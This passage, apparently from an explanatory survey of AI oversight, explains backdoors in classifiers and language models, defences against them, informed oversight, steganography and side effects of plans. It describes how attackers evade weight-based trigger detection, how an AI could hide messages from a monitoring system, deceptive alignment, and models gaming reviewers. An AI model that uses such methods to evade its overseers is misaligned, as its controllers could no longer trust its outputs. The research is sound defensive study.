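where VC is the VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The ½ is what guessing achieves. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in ten million, the defender loses about one game in 10,000, give or take that constant. If the backdoor changes one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guess.

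The defence tests whether the classifier's output on the suspicious input can be predicted from its outputs on other inputs. The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the classifier's outputs on them, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspicious input. Most batches of this size include no inputs on which the attacker changed the classifier's output. The defender repeats this with new batches and rejects the suspicious input if most of the predictions disagree with the actual output.

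The defence fails when a model's outputs on other inputs give no information about its output on the trigger. Suppose a class of models includes one for every possible labelling of 1,000 particular inputs, and the attacker makes these the only inputs that occur. The attacker can then change the trigger's label without affecting the other 999, so checking those labels cannot reveal the change. Networks with billions of weights can have VC dimensions in the billions or more, so for such networks the guarantee covers only backdoors that change the output on far fewer than one input in a billion.

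### What an efficient defender can do

The general version of this defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, they show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any computation of manageable length. They assume that one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, as Kalavasis and colleagues do for their backdoor.

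The attacker starts with an f that uses a secret key to produce random-looking outputs, and obfuscates it. After the draw, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same outputs on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about f's output on the trigger. The attacker then adds the opposite of that output as a separate stored value, and obfuscates the result to get f*.

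We can show that the defender can't recognise this by comparing both programs with a third, which has the punctured key and the correct stored value. The third program behaves exactly like f, so after obfuscation no efficient test can tell the two apart. It differs from f* only in whether the stored value is correct, and the punctured key doesn't help anyone determine that. So no efficient test can distinguish f* from f, even though the defender has the trigger, the only one of the 2^n inputs on which the backdoor changes the output.

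A defender can sometimes catch inputs that trigger a backdoor by looking at how the model reaches its answer, as with decision trees. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2^30 reaches a given leaf (end point) 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million ends up that deep. A backdoor that changes the tree's answer on very few inputs requires a deep leaf, usually in the backdoored tree, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one. This check takes no longer than running the tree.

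Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic and would like to find more. Finding them isn't easy, even for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every step receives only common combinations of values when the trigger arrives, so a defender looking for unusual steps would find none.

The removal methods assume an attacker who can choose the input but not the true function, while the defences in this game assume one who can choose the function but not the trigger. If a bank's supplier could choose both the function and the trigger, neither guarantee would apply.

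Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of being in training and misbehaves when it does not. They acknowledge that the trigger need not be random in that case. They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying there, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. However, developers have a record of the whole training process, and what a defender knows about how the backdoor got in matters a great deal. In the obfuscation attack, for example, a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

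### Backdoors planted through training data

Attackers often plant backdoors by *poisoning*, which means adding examples to the training data that teach the model to misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who have a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. The rule can affect training only through the labels of the examples, so the training program, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on it. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work.

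Kaneko proves that such a backdoor cannot be both easy to plant and hard to work out from examples. During training, the model receives inputs that the attacker has used a rule to label as triggers or non-triggers. If the attack succeeds, the finished model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so it has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training program on them and get a model that recognises triggers about as well.

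If no efficient method can learn the backdoor's rule from examples, the attacker can't train it into the model either, so the backdoor doesn't work. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the training labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the models had to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. One rule, which was easy to learn, counted a list as a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The other rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and counted the list as a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Recovering such weights is a known hard problem related to lattices, though lists of 16 numbers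 are shorter than cryptographers would use.

The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned a copy of the same model on equally many examples. With 10,000 triggers, the results on new inputs were as follows, where 50 per cent is chance:

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that set off the backdoor and the share of other inputs that don't. With sixteen secret weights, the models still scored 82 to 87 per cent on their training examples, many of which they had memorised without learning the rule.

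In another experiment, the rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together in a text. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5 per cent. The defender's median was either the same as the attacker's or one size larger. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words as triggers, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defender's 84, 80 and 88 per cent.

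The proof covers a defender who copies the attacker's training exactly. In the experiments, the defenders instead trained their models to answer yes or no, which is some evidence that a defender doesn't need to use the same procedure.

The main limit is that the defender must already have labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show how to get them, and an attacker can make triggers rare or hard to recognise. A bank that has just received a classifier has no such examples. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to block the attacker's new ones.

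Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the backdoored model. Kaneko used an existing tool called Piccolo to search for likely trigger strings, and used the model's responses as labels. This worked as well as perfect labels when the rule required one or two strings. With three to eight strings it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

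The theorem doesn't contradict the 2022 results, because those backdoors enter through the random numbers or through direct changes to the model.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model, which Piccolo has to run many times. The method applies to a model fine-tuned from a base model the defender trusts, so the defender can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and see exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

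If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the weight changes in the early layers that process this word should affect it unusually strongly. The method therefore scores each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes act on it. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. To correct for this, Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes, then flags the token that stands out most.

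In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with wrong answers about capital cities. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the calculation before creating any of these triggers, which makes the result more convincing, although some of them later influenced which layers were read. A defender can try the identified word on the model, and could then collect the examples that Kaneko's defender needs.

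The method fails against attackers who know how it works. Khilar trained eight models, using two of the triggers, to keep the method's score for the trigger low. The method failed to identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoors still worked every time with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Attackers can also defeat the method by keeping the relevant changes out of the layers it reads.

Khilar tested the method on one artificial task and on models with at most half a billion parameters, and related methods have become much less reliable on larger models. The method can show a defender what to look for, but it finds a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

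### Verified training

The bank can prevent the white-box backdoors of 2022 by helping to choose the random numbers that training starts from.

The bank and Snoogle each pick a random string of bits. Before revealing it, each sends the other a *commitment*, which fixes the sender's string without showing it. They then reveal both strings and combine them, writing 0 wherever the two bits agree and 1 wherever they differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If the bank's string is random, so is the result, whatever Snoogle picked. Snoogle therefore can't choose starting weights for which it has a key. This would also stop Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, whose key Snoogle would have to generate together with the weights.

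Snoogle then trains the classifier and gives the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data with those random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discussed such arrangements in their 2022 paper and noted that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They thought it a more serious problem that the arrangement helps only customers who hire Snoogle for its computing power.

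The bank in the example hired Snoogle for its expertise, so Snoogle chooses the data and the type of network and writes the training program. Suppose Snoogle adds to the data a few thousand applications whose requested amount ends in 17, all labelled "approve". Honest training on this data will produce a classifier with a backdoor, and Snoogle's proof that it followed the agreed procedure will be valid. To object, the bank would have to notice what is wrong with the data, or with a training program that may be as hard to check as any other, and this would require much of the expertise it was paying Snoogle for.

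A bank with some expertise can limit Snoogle's choices by insisting on a published training program that many others have examined and by supplying its own past applications as inputs. If Snoogle then controls only the labels, Kaneko's theorem applies, and the bank could learn the rule behind any backdoor from enough examples of triggers. But it may not have those examples until Snoogle's customers have used the backdoor.

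## A text that may be copied or may carry a hidden message

Snoogle knows whether it planted a backdoor, but the bank doesn't. A student who hands in a copied essay likewise knows where it came from, while the teacher may know far more about the subject and still see only a good essay. In 2016 Christiano called this difficulty for AI systems the *informed oversight problem*. The maker of an output may know something relevant to its value that the evaluator who rewards the maker hasn't noticed.

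*Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, gives a more exact statement. Let U(y) be the true value of an output y, and B(y) the score the evaluator gives it. The evaluator wants U(y) to be high, but the maker's reward is B(y). The two aims coincide if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) for the maker, meaning that the maker can't predict which way the score will be wrong. If a teacher's marks are randomly 2 points too high or too low, students still do best by writing the best essay they can. If the teacher gives 8 points to a copied essay worth 1, the student who copied it can predict that error.

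Choosing an evaluator who is smarter than the maker isn't enough to prevent such errors, because the maker may think of something while producing the output that never occurs to the evaluator.

### Copying from a library

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) give the example of an AI system trained to write novels. Even a system much less intelligent than a person could copy an existing novel and reword it by some simple rule. A text search would miss the copying, but a person comparing the two novels would see it.

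Suppose the library has a million books and each comparison takes ten minutes. A maker who copies has to open only one book, and if somebody names that book, the evaluator can confirm the copying in ten minutes. But confirming that the text doesn't copy any of the books takes a million comparisons, or about 19 years without a break.

A reviewer who is given the title of the source can confirm that a text was copied, but confirming that it is original requires searching the whole library and finding no source. This search is more manageable than the ones for formulas, because doubling the library only doubles the work, and software could compare texts much faster than a person. But the software has to recognise reworded text as well as a person does, or the maker can use a rewording that it misses.

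Training may favour copying, because copying is easier than writing and gets the same reward if nobody notices. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar effect when AI systems do alignment research: their mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of one kind and 10 per cent of the other. Nine in ten of the mistakes that get through are then of the second kind, and training that penalises only the mistakes reviewers catch will push that share higher. The paper also predicts that AI systems that share weights and training data will make more closely related mistakes than different people do, so a second opinion from a similar system may add little.

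### Sudokus, one-way functions and cat pictures

In one of Arbital's examples, the evaluator wants part of a solution to a sudoku. The maker solves the whole puzzle and hands over some of the numbers. The evaluator may be unable to tell whether these numbers belong to any full solution, because the solutions it finds itself will mostly be different. The example needs a very large grid with many solutions, since a newspaper sudoku has only one, which the evaluator could find and compare with the numbers.

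Another example uses a one-way function called SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits and is hard to reverse. Write O for this function, and suppose the evaluator wants a string equal to O(111x) for some short x, where 111x is x with three 1s in front. The maker can pick any short x and compute the result, but the evaluator sees only 256 random-looking bits. (If x could be any length, probably every 256-bit string would qualify.)

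The evaluator could also ask for the opposite, a string that is not O(111x) for any short x. If "short" means at most 100 bits, fewer than 2^101 of the 2^256 possible strings are bad, so a maker who tosses a coin 256 times is practically certain to succeed. But the evaluator can't tell the result from a bad string made with a random x.

*Steganography* means hiding messages in things that look innocent. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system A that makes pictures of cats, and a system B that has to make sure A isn't sending messages to a third system, C. A colour picture usually stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel. Changing the last binary digit of one of these numbers changes the colour too little for anyone to see. A picture with a million pixels has three million such digits, enough to store about 60,000 words. If A encrypts the message with C's public key, it will look like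 random digits. In this example, a picture with no message also has random digits there, so B can't tell the two apart without C's private key, however intelligent it is.

B therefore must give both kinds of picture the same score. More generally, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, filtering a language model's harmful outputs is computationally intractable in some settings.

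B could still replace the last digits with random ones. This would destroy any message there without revealing whether one existed, much as Goldwasser and colleagues' methods remove a backdoor without detecting it. But A could also hide a message in the content of the picture. By choosing one of 1,024 equally good pictures, it can send ten bits that no change to the last digits will remove. Arbital discusses a similar remedy for the string example, requiring the maker to produce its string in a provably random way, but expresses doubt that this would work for very different problems.

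### Who can supply the evidence

A comment on the Arbital entry separates outputs that their maker can justify from outputs that can be briefly proved bad but not briefly proved good. Plagiarism belongs in the second group, because there can be a short proof that a text was copied but not that it is original.

| What the evaluator wants | Short proof that the output is good | Short proof that it is bad |
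|---|---|---|
| Part of a sudoku solution | The completed grid | None in general |
| A string equal to O(111x) | x | None known |
| A string not equal to O(111x) | None known | x |
| An original text | None known | The title of the source |
| A cat picture with no message | None known | The message and the random numbers used to encrypt it |

For the first two, the evaluator can refuse to reward an output that comes without its proof. Supplying the proof takes an honest maker almost no extra work, because it already has the completed grid or the x it used.

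In the other cases, an honest maker can't prove that it didn't cheat, just as an honest trainer can't show from a model's weights that they hold no key. A maker that cheated is often the only one with the proof, and has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The comment adds that realistic outputs will have many arguments on both sides, so the problem becomes how to get the maker to reveal the arguments against its own work. An evaluator might instead reward a second system for finding them, as in debate.

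### Looking at the maker's reasoning

The evaluator could ask to see how the maker reached its output. An evaluator who could use everything the maker knew would no longer make errors that the maker could predict. For plagiarism, this works well if the maker looks up books in an external library, because a log will show which ones it opened. But training may have stored the novel in the maker's weights, which leaves no log. Arbital points out that the evaluator would need to understand something about the maker's internal workings, and that a method that assumed less about them would be better.

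Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps if the reasoning mentions the source, but the evaluator has to judge the reasoning too, and it may leave something out.

The evaluator could also reject any output whose reasoning is unclear, as Christiano would do with programs. But some things work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, so an evaluator who insisted on an explanation would have rejected it.

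### Paying for explanations

Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that the maker deliver a report with each output. A report on a novel might list the works that the novel copies or refers to. The report should be as informative as possible, even if it lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues note that it isn't clear what form such reports should take in general. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden message or an offence that nobody had thought of.

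The evaluator also has to give the maker a reason to write an honest report. The simplest reward is the score for the output plus a bonus for how informative the report is. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, explains why this fails. Suppose an original essay earns 6 points. A copied essay earns 8 if the report hides the source, but only 4 if the report names it, with 1 point for the essay and a bonus of 3 for naming the source. The maker does best by copying and keeping quiet. If the evaluator raises the bonus to 10, copying and confessing earns 11, so the maker will copy to have something to confess. No bonus makes honest work the best choice here, because copying and keeping quiet still earns 8.

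Saunders proposes that the evaluator score each output before reading its explanation, but using what it learned from all earlier explanations. The evaluator then adds a bonus only if the explanation contains new information. The first time the maker copies an essay and admits it, it gets 8 points for the essay and a 3-point bonus, for a total of 11. If it tries the same trick again, the evaluator recognises it and gives 1 point and no bonus, so an original essay scores higher. Training treats each output as a separate episode, so the maker gains nothing by keeping a trick secret for later.

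The explanation has to help the evaluator check more than one output. If the maker discloses only that its essay is a reworded chapter of *Middlemarch*, it can earn another bonus with each of the other 999,999 books in the library. If it discloses its rewording rule, the evaluator can reverse the rule and have a computer search the whole library for a match.

Saunders acknowledges that training would be much harder, because the maker gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once. The maker may also learn to use a trick before it can explain it, and until it can, nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Tricks that have no general explanation would remain. The evaluator also has to be able to tolerate the first use of each trick, which is fine for essays but not for an attack on a computer network.

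Saunders suggests that if the maker can eventually explain every trick, it will be aligned "in the limit" of this process. The evaluator's approval would then be trustworthy after enough rounds, but nobody can say how many are enough, so the evaluator learns little from this about the essay it is judging today.

### Rare checks and large penalties

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tries deterrence instead. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment has to be larger if it is less certain. An evaluator who can't search the whole library can compare each essay with a few random books and impose a heavy penalty if one of them matches.

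Let v be the reward for the best honest output, and g the extra reward for a cheating one if the evaluator doesn't notice. Suppose the evaluator detects cheating with probability p and then deducts a penalty L. The average rewards are:

- v for honest work;
- v + g − pL for cheating.

Honest work scores at least as well as copying on average if pL ≥ g, where p is the chance of catching the copying, L is the penalty, and g is how many more points undetected copying earns than honest work. The penalty therefore has to be at least g/p. In the essay example, undetected copying earns 8 points and honest work earns 6, so g is 2. If the evaluator checks 1,000 random books out of a million, p is 0.001 and the penalty has to be at least 2,000 points. If the evaluator checks only one random book, the penalty has to be at least 2 million points. Checking 1,000 books takes a week and checking one takes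 ten minutes, while checking all million would take 19 years.

This works only if the maker responds to its average reward, including a penalty it may never have received. Saunders assumes that the maker correctly models the reward scheme. When p is 0.001, a system that learns purely by trial and error would receive on average one penalty for about every 1,000 times it cheats, with a 37 per cent chance of none in 1,000 attempts. Until the first penalty, it would learn that copying increases its reward. Developers also often cap rewards, because extreme ones can make training unstable. With a cap of 100 points, p would have to be at least 0.02, which means checking 20,000 books for every essay.

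Large penalties also make false alarms do more harm. If the evaluator wrongly penalises honest work with probability q, honest work earns v − qL on average, and the penalty L must be at least g/(p − q). If p is 0.001 and q is 0.0009, that is 20,000 points. An honest writer would then lose an average of 18 points per essay to penalties, three times what the essay earns, and would do better to write nothing.

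Even if the evaluator never raises a false alarm, the maker could accidentally repeat a book it hasn't read. Saunders gives the example of a maker choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. Accidental overlap is more likely with Shakespeare because so many books discuss him, so the maker may choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable.

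The penalty can also encourage the maker to avoid detection. If the maker thinks its output breaks the rules with probability f, the chance of detecting the fault is p, and the penalty is L, then its expected loss is f × p × L. The maker can reduce this loss by lowering f, as the evaluator wants, or by lowering p, which means choosing outputs whose faults are hardest to find. The evaluator can remove the incentive to lower p by setting the penalty for each output at K/p, where K is a constant, because the expected loss is then f × K. But the evaluator rarely knows p. Saunders suggests using a lower estimate of p, which keeps the penalty large enough but brings back some of the incentive to avoid detection.

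The plagiarism example is also unusually easy because, if the maker copied from the library, the library is certain to contain the evidence. For deception in general, Saunders considers drawing texts at random from all texts up to some length, in the hope that one will explain what the maker did. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces. If only one of them explains the deception, the penalty has to be about 10^143 times the gain. The evaluator can ignore most of these strings because they are gibberish, but Saunders warns that some might lead the evaluator to judge a safe output forbidden.

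## A plan whose side effects cannot all be listed

An evaluator looking for copying knows that a matching book would prove it, but an evaluator checking a plan may not know what to look for. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a cheaper water supply. The system proposes closing an old reservoir and pumping water from a river instead, with a six-week timetable for opening valves and starting pumps. The stated goal is to keep every tap running at a lower cost. Any other change the plan causes is a *side effect*.

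The city's engineers want to approve the plan only if no side effect does serious harm. They may never think of a harmful effect, or they may think of it but be unable to work out whether the plan causes it. They may also predict an effect correctly and still not know whether to count it as harm.

### Effects that nobody thought to represent

In the 1960s, AI researchers ran into the difficulty of listing effects when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of a red object in a house. One formula states that an object has a new colour after someone paints it, and another that it has a new position after someone moves it. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, we expect it to still be blue. But the formulas imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving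 an object changes its colour.

The obvious repair is to add a *frame axiom* for each thing that an action leaves unchanged. Most actions leave most things unchanged, so describing M actions and N properties takes almost M × N axioms. With 200 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, the water plan would need nearly 200,000 statements such as "opening valve 12 does not change the age of pump 3". The *frame problem* is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without writing all these axioms.

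Researchers mostly use a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", under which a property is assumed to stay the same unless there is evidence that it changes. The rule has an open-ended set of exceptions. For example, moving an object changes its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion, and according to the Encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

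The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes someone flipping a switch that turns off a light. Somebody else then walks into a chair in the dark and knocks it into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. Writing all such effects into the description of flipping the switch quickly becomes unmanageable. If one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb of its own, a complete description of flipping it takes 2^(n+1) separate laws, or about two million for 20 circuits.

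Thielscher's solution uses small causal rules that each link one change to another, such as "closing the first switch turns on the bulb if the second switch is closed". A program works out an action's direct effect, then applies these rules one at a time until the description of the world is consistent again. The rules have to specify which change causes which. If the program were given only the fact that the bulb is lit exactly when both switches are closed, it could also derive that closing the first switch leaves the bulb dark and makes the second switch spring open.

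With methods like these, the engineers can trace long chains of effects through a model of the water system. But suppose the city's old lead pipes have a mineral coating that keeps lead out of the water, and river water slowly dissolves it. If the model covers pressures, flows and tank levels but not the coating, no rule connects the new source to lead. The engineers will then conclude, by the law of inertia, that the water stays safe to drink, and the plan will poison people even if every calculation is correct.

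The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the wider difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its beliefs about where the cup is, and also about where the spoon in it is. It can't reconsider everything it knows after every movement, so it has to consider only what is relevant. But what is relevant depends on the task, and Fodor argued that nothing can be ruled out in advance. The engineers still have to decide where to stop looking. Pointing out that people also overlook consequences and manage well enough doesn't help them decide, though it is a reasonable reply when mistakes do little harm.

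Developers of much simpler machines also have trouble foreseeing every side effect. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give two examples in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, apparently mistaking it for dust. This problem was discovered only after people in Asia started using such machines. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars avoided obstacles, as their makers intended, but lacked the information that edging forward could startle the birds into moving.

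"This plan has no harmful side effects" is an absence claim, and it is harder to check than the claims about neural networks in one respect, because the engineers have no list of the possible side effects. There are too many black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels to test, but we know exactly which images are possible and that there are 2^100 of them. The engineers can't calculate what share of the possible side effects they have checked. The claim can still be refuted. A chemist who thinks of the coating can explain the danger in two sentences and test it with a piece of old pipe and some river water.

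### Tracing effects through a complete model

Now suppose the model does contain everything that matters, including the coating. If the timetable is fixed and each step has only one possible result, a computer can easily work out the effects by applying the steps in order and reporting what changes.

This becomes much harder if people can depart from the timetable. Operators will open and close valves in response to leaks and droughts, so the engineers also want to know whether any sequence of permitted operations could leave the hospital without water. Mathematically, this is the same problem as deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal, with the hospital losing its water as the goal.

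Researchers often study that question in STRIPS, a simple notation for planning problems. A state is a list of facts that are each true or false. An operator is available when certain facts hold (its preconditions), and using it makes certain facts true or false (its postconditions). *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether any sequence of operators reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP. The paper also identified restrictions that make the problem tractable.

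The problem remains hard even when the operators are simple. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, note that Bylander's result holds even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. With at most one of each, the problem is still NP-hard, and nobody knows whether it is in NP.

A problem of this kind can be outside NP because even the shortest plan may be extremely long. Suppose a safety system lets operators open a valve only when all the lower-numbered valves are open, and opening it closes all of those. Starting with every valve closed, getting three valves open at once takes seven steps, and getting thirty open takes over a billion. If the hospital loses its water only when all thirty are open, the claim that it will never lose water is false, but the counterexample would take about 2,000 years to carry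 out at one step a minute, so the engineers can sensibly ignore it. If they ask only about sequences of up to 1,000 steps, any counterexample is short enough to check, and the question is back in coNP.

The problem is harder when operators can't see everything, such as the inside of a buried pipe, and an action may have several possible results, each with some probability. Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that for problems like this, with no limit on the length of a plan, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. This is true even for models with only a few states, because a planner who can't see which state the system is in has to work with a probability for each state, and there are infinitely many ways to assign those probabilities.

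As with a program that may delete files, a search will eventually find such a plan if one exists, but can never confirm that none does. If "success" means contaminating the water, for example, no general method can confirm that every sequence of operations has at most a 1 per cent chance of contaminating it, though a single counterexample would refute this.

The undecidability depends on unlimited time. If the city asks only about the next thirty years, and operators act at most once a minute, the number of possible sequences is finite, so the question is decidable, though probably intractable. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* (Rintanen, 2012) allows unlimited time but does not use expected rewards. It covers plans that maintain a property forever, such as "the hospital has water", and plans that reach a goal again and again.

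Engineers who know all of a plan's effects still have to judge them together. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examined the problems anyone faces in trying to follow three families of moral theory, which judge actions by their outcomes, by rules or by the character they express. Stenseke found that most of these problems are intractable and some are undecidable.

Stenseke introduces the subject with a salad bar. A diner who picks every ingredient they like will finish quickly but may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, which he finds disgusting. To be sure of the best salad, the diner has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 of them. Considering one per second would take about 34 years. The parts of a water plan can also combine badly. River water and extra chlorine may each be acceptable, but chlorine reacts with organic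 matter in river water to form harmful compounds.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but he acknowledges that a choice can be good enough without being the best. Approval usually requires only that. The diner needs 34 years to find the best salad but only one second to tell whether the salad on their plate is edible. Similarly, the city can approve the plan without comparing it with every alternative. But Stenseke assumes that the diner can imagine tastes perfectly, and nobody can predict the consequences of a water plan nearly that well.

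### The argument that harm is undecidable

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers programs that receive a description of the world and act on the world. It uses the theory of computation to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every such program and description, whether running the program on that description will harm humans.

The proof is the same as the one about file deletion, except that the second step is an instruction that harms humans. So no algorithm can both allow every harmless program and block every harmful one.

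In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge traces the core of the mathematical argument to Rice's theorem of 1953. Melo and colleagues list similar results about whether people can control or monitor AI systems, and whether a system complies with ethical rules.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that evaluators of a superintelligent machine can't limit themselves to programs that are easy to check. They define such a machine as one that can simulate any Turing machine, and they assume that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs. In their view, a machine couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change under those restrictions.

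CSER disagrees, arguing that engineers could build a very capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and nobody concludes from this ability that people are unpredictable in principle. CSER grants that the consequences of a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

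CSER has the stronger argument. A machine that can run any program doesn't have to run one that nobody understands. Alfonseca and colleagues write that people will have to accept some error rate, however small, when they decide whether a machine is harmful. But a checker that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless can err only by blocking harmless programs, so the theorem doesn't force anyone to let a harmful one through.

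The result also has little bearing on the water plan. The timetable is a short list of operations that ends after six weeks, so people can work out what it tells the pumps to do without a general method. The danger comes from what river water does to the pipes over the following years. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harming humans is an explicit instruction in the program's language, but the water plan only has instructions to open valves and start pumps.

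### When to judge an effect

Suppose the engineers know every effect of the plan and when it happens. The plan saves the city 1 million a year, but in year 15 the city has to spend 30 million on new pipes. The city gains 10 million over 10 years, loses 10 million over 20 years, and gains 10 million over 40 years. Whether this is a bad plan therefore depends on the time horizon, which somebody has to choose.

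Großmann gives a more extreme example, in which an AI system invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers could reasonably have called the system aligned, given what people knew and wanted at the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judged the system by its consequences would have to call it misaligned, even though neither the system nor its output had changed.

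Later discoveries can have the same effect. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target, which seems harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar binding process, so the same work could help someone make a weapon. An evaluator could not have found this out however much they checked the original request, because the pathogen may not have existed yet.

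Großmann compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time and not by how it turned out. He argues that people should likewise assess alignment against a target they fixed in advance. Otherwise they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards and count it as misalignment.

People find this standard hard to apply once they know the outcome. In a 1995 experiment cited by Großmann, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the decision not to take precautions was negligent.

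For the water plan, the negligence standard gives a clear answer in some cases. If scientists discover in 2060 that a pipe material everyone had thought safe is toxic, the engineers who approved it were not at fault. The case of the lead is less clear, because the engineers didn't know about the coating but could have found out. What counts as knowable depends on how hard they should have looked, which brings back Fodor's question of when to stop. The standard also protects only the engineers' reputation, since a plan can deserve approval given everything anyone could have known and still do great harm.

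### Restricting plans to reversible steps

Several groups of researchers have looked for ways to avoid side effects without listing them. The simplest is to allow only steps that can be undone, or to reward an AI system for staying able to return to its starting state. The city can then reopen the reservoir if the river water causes trouble.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain why this fails for many tasks. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs. Once the system breaks one, it can't return to the starting state and loses the whole reward, so it has no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen. The water plan is also irreversible from the first day, because people drink the water.

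The evaluator also has to trust that a step that looks reversible is reversible. If the city switches back to the reservoir after a year, every valve, pump and tank in the model returns to its original state. The plan passes the test because the model doesn't include the coating on the pipes, which doesn't come back.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

Krakovna and colleagues reason that side effects matter because they can interfere with what people may want to do later. If a robot breaks a vase on its way across a room, nobody can later put flowers in it. They therefore give the system an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

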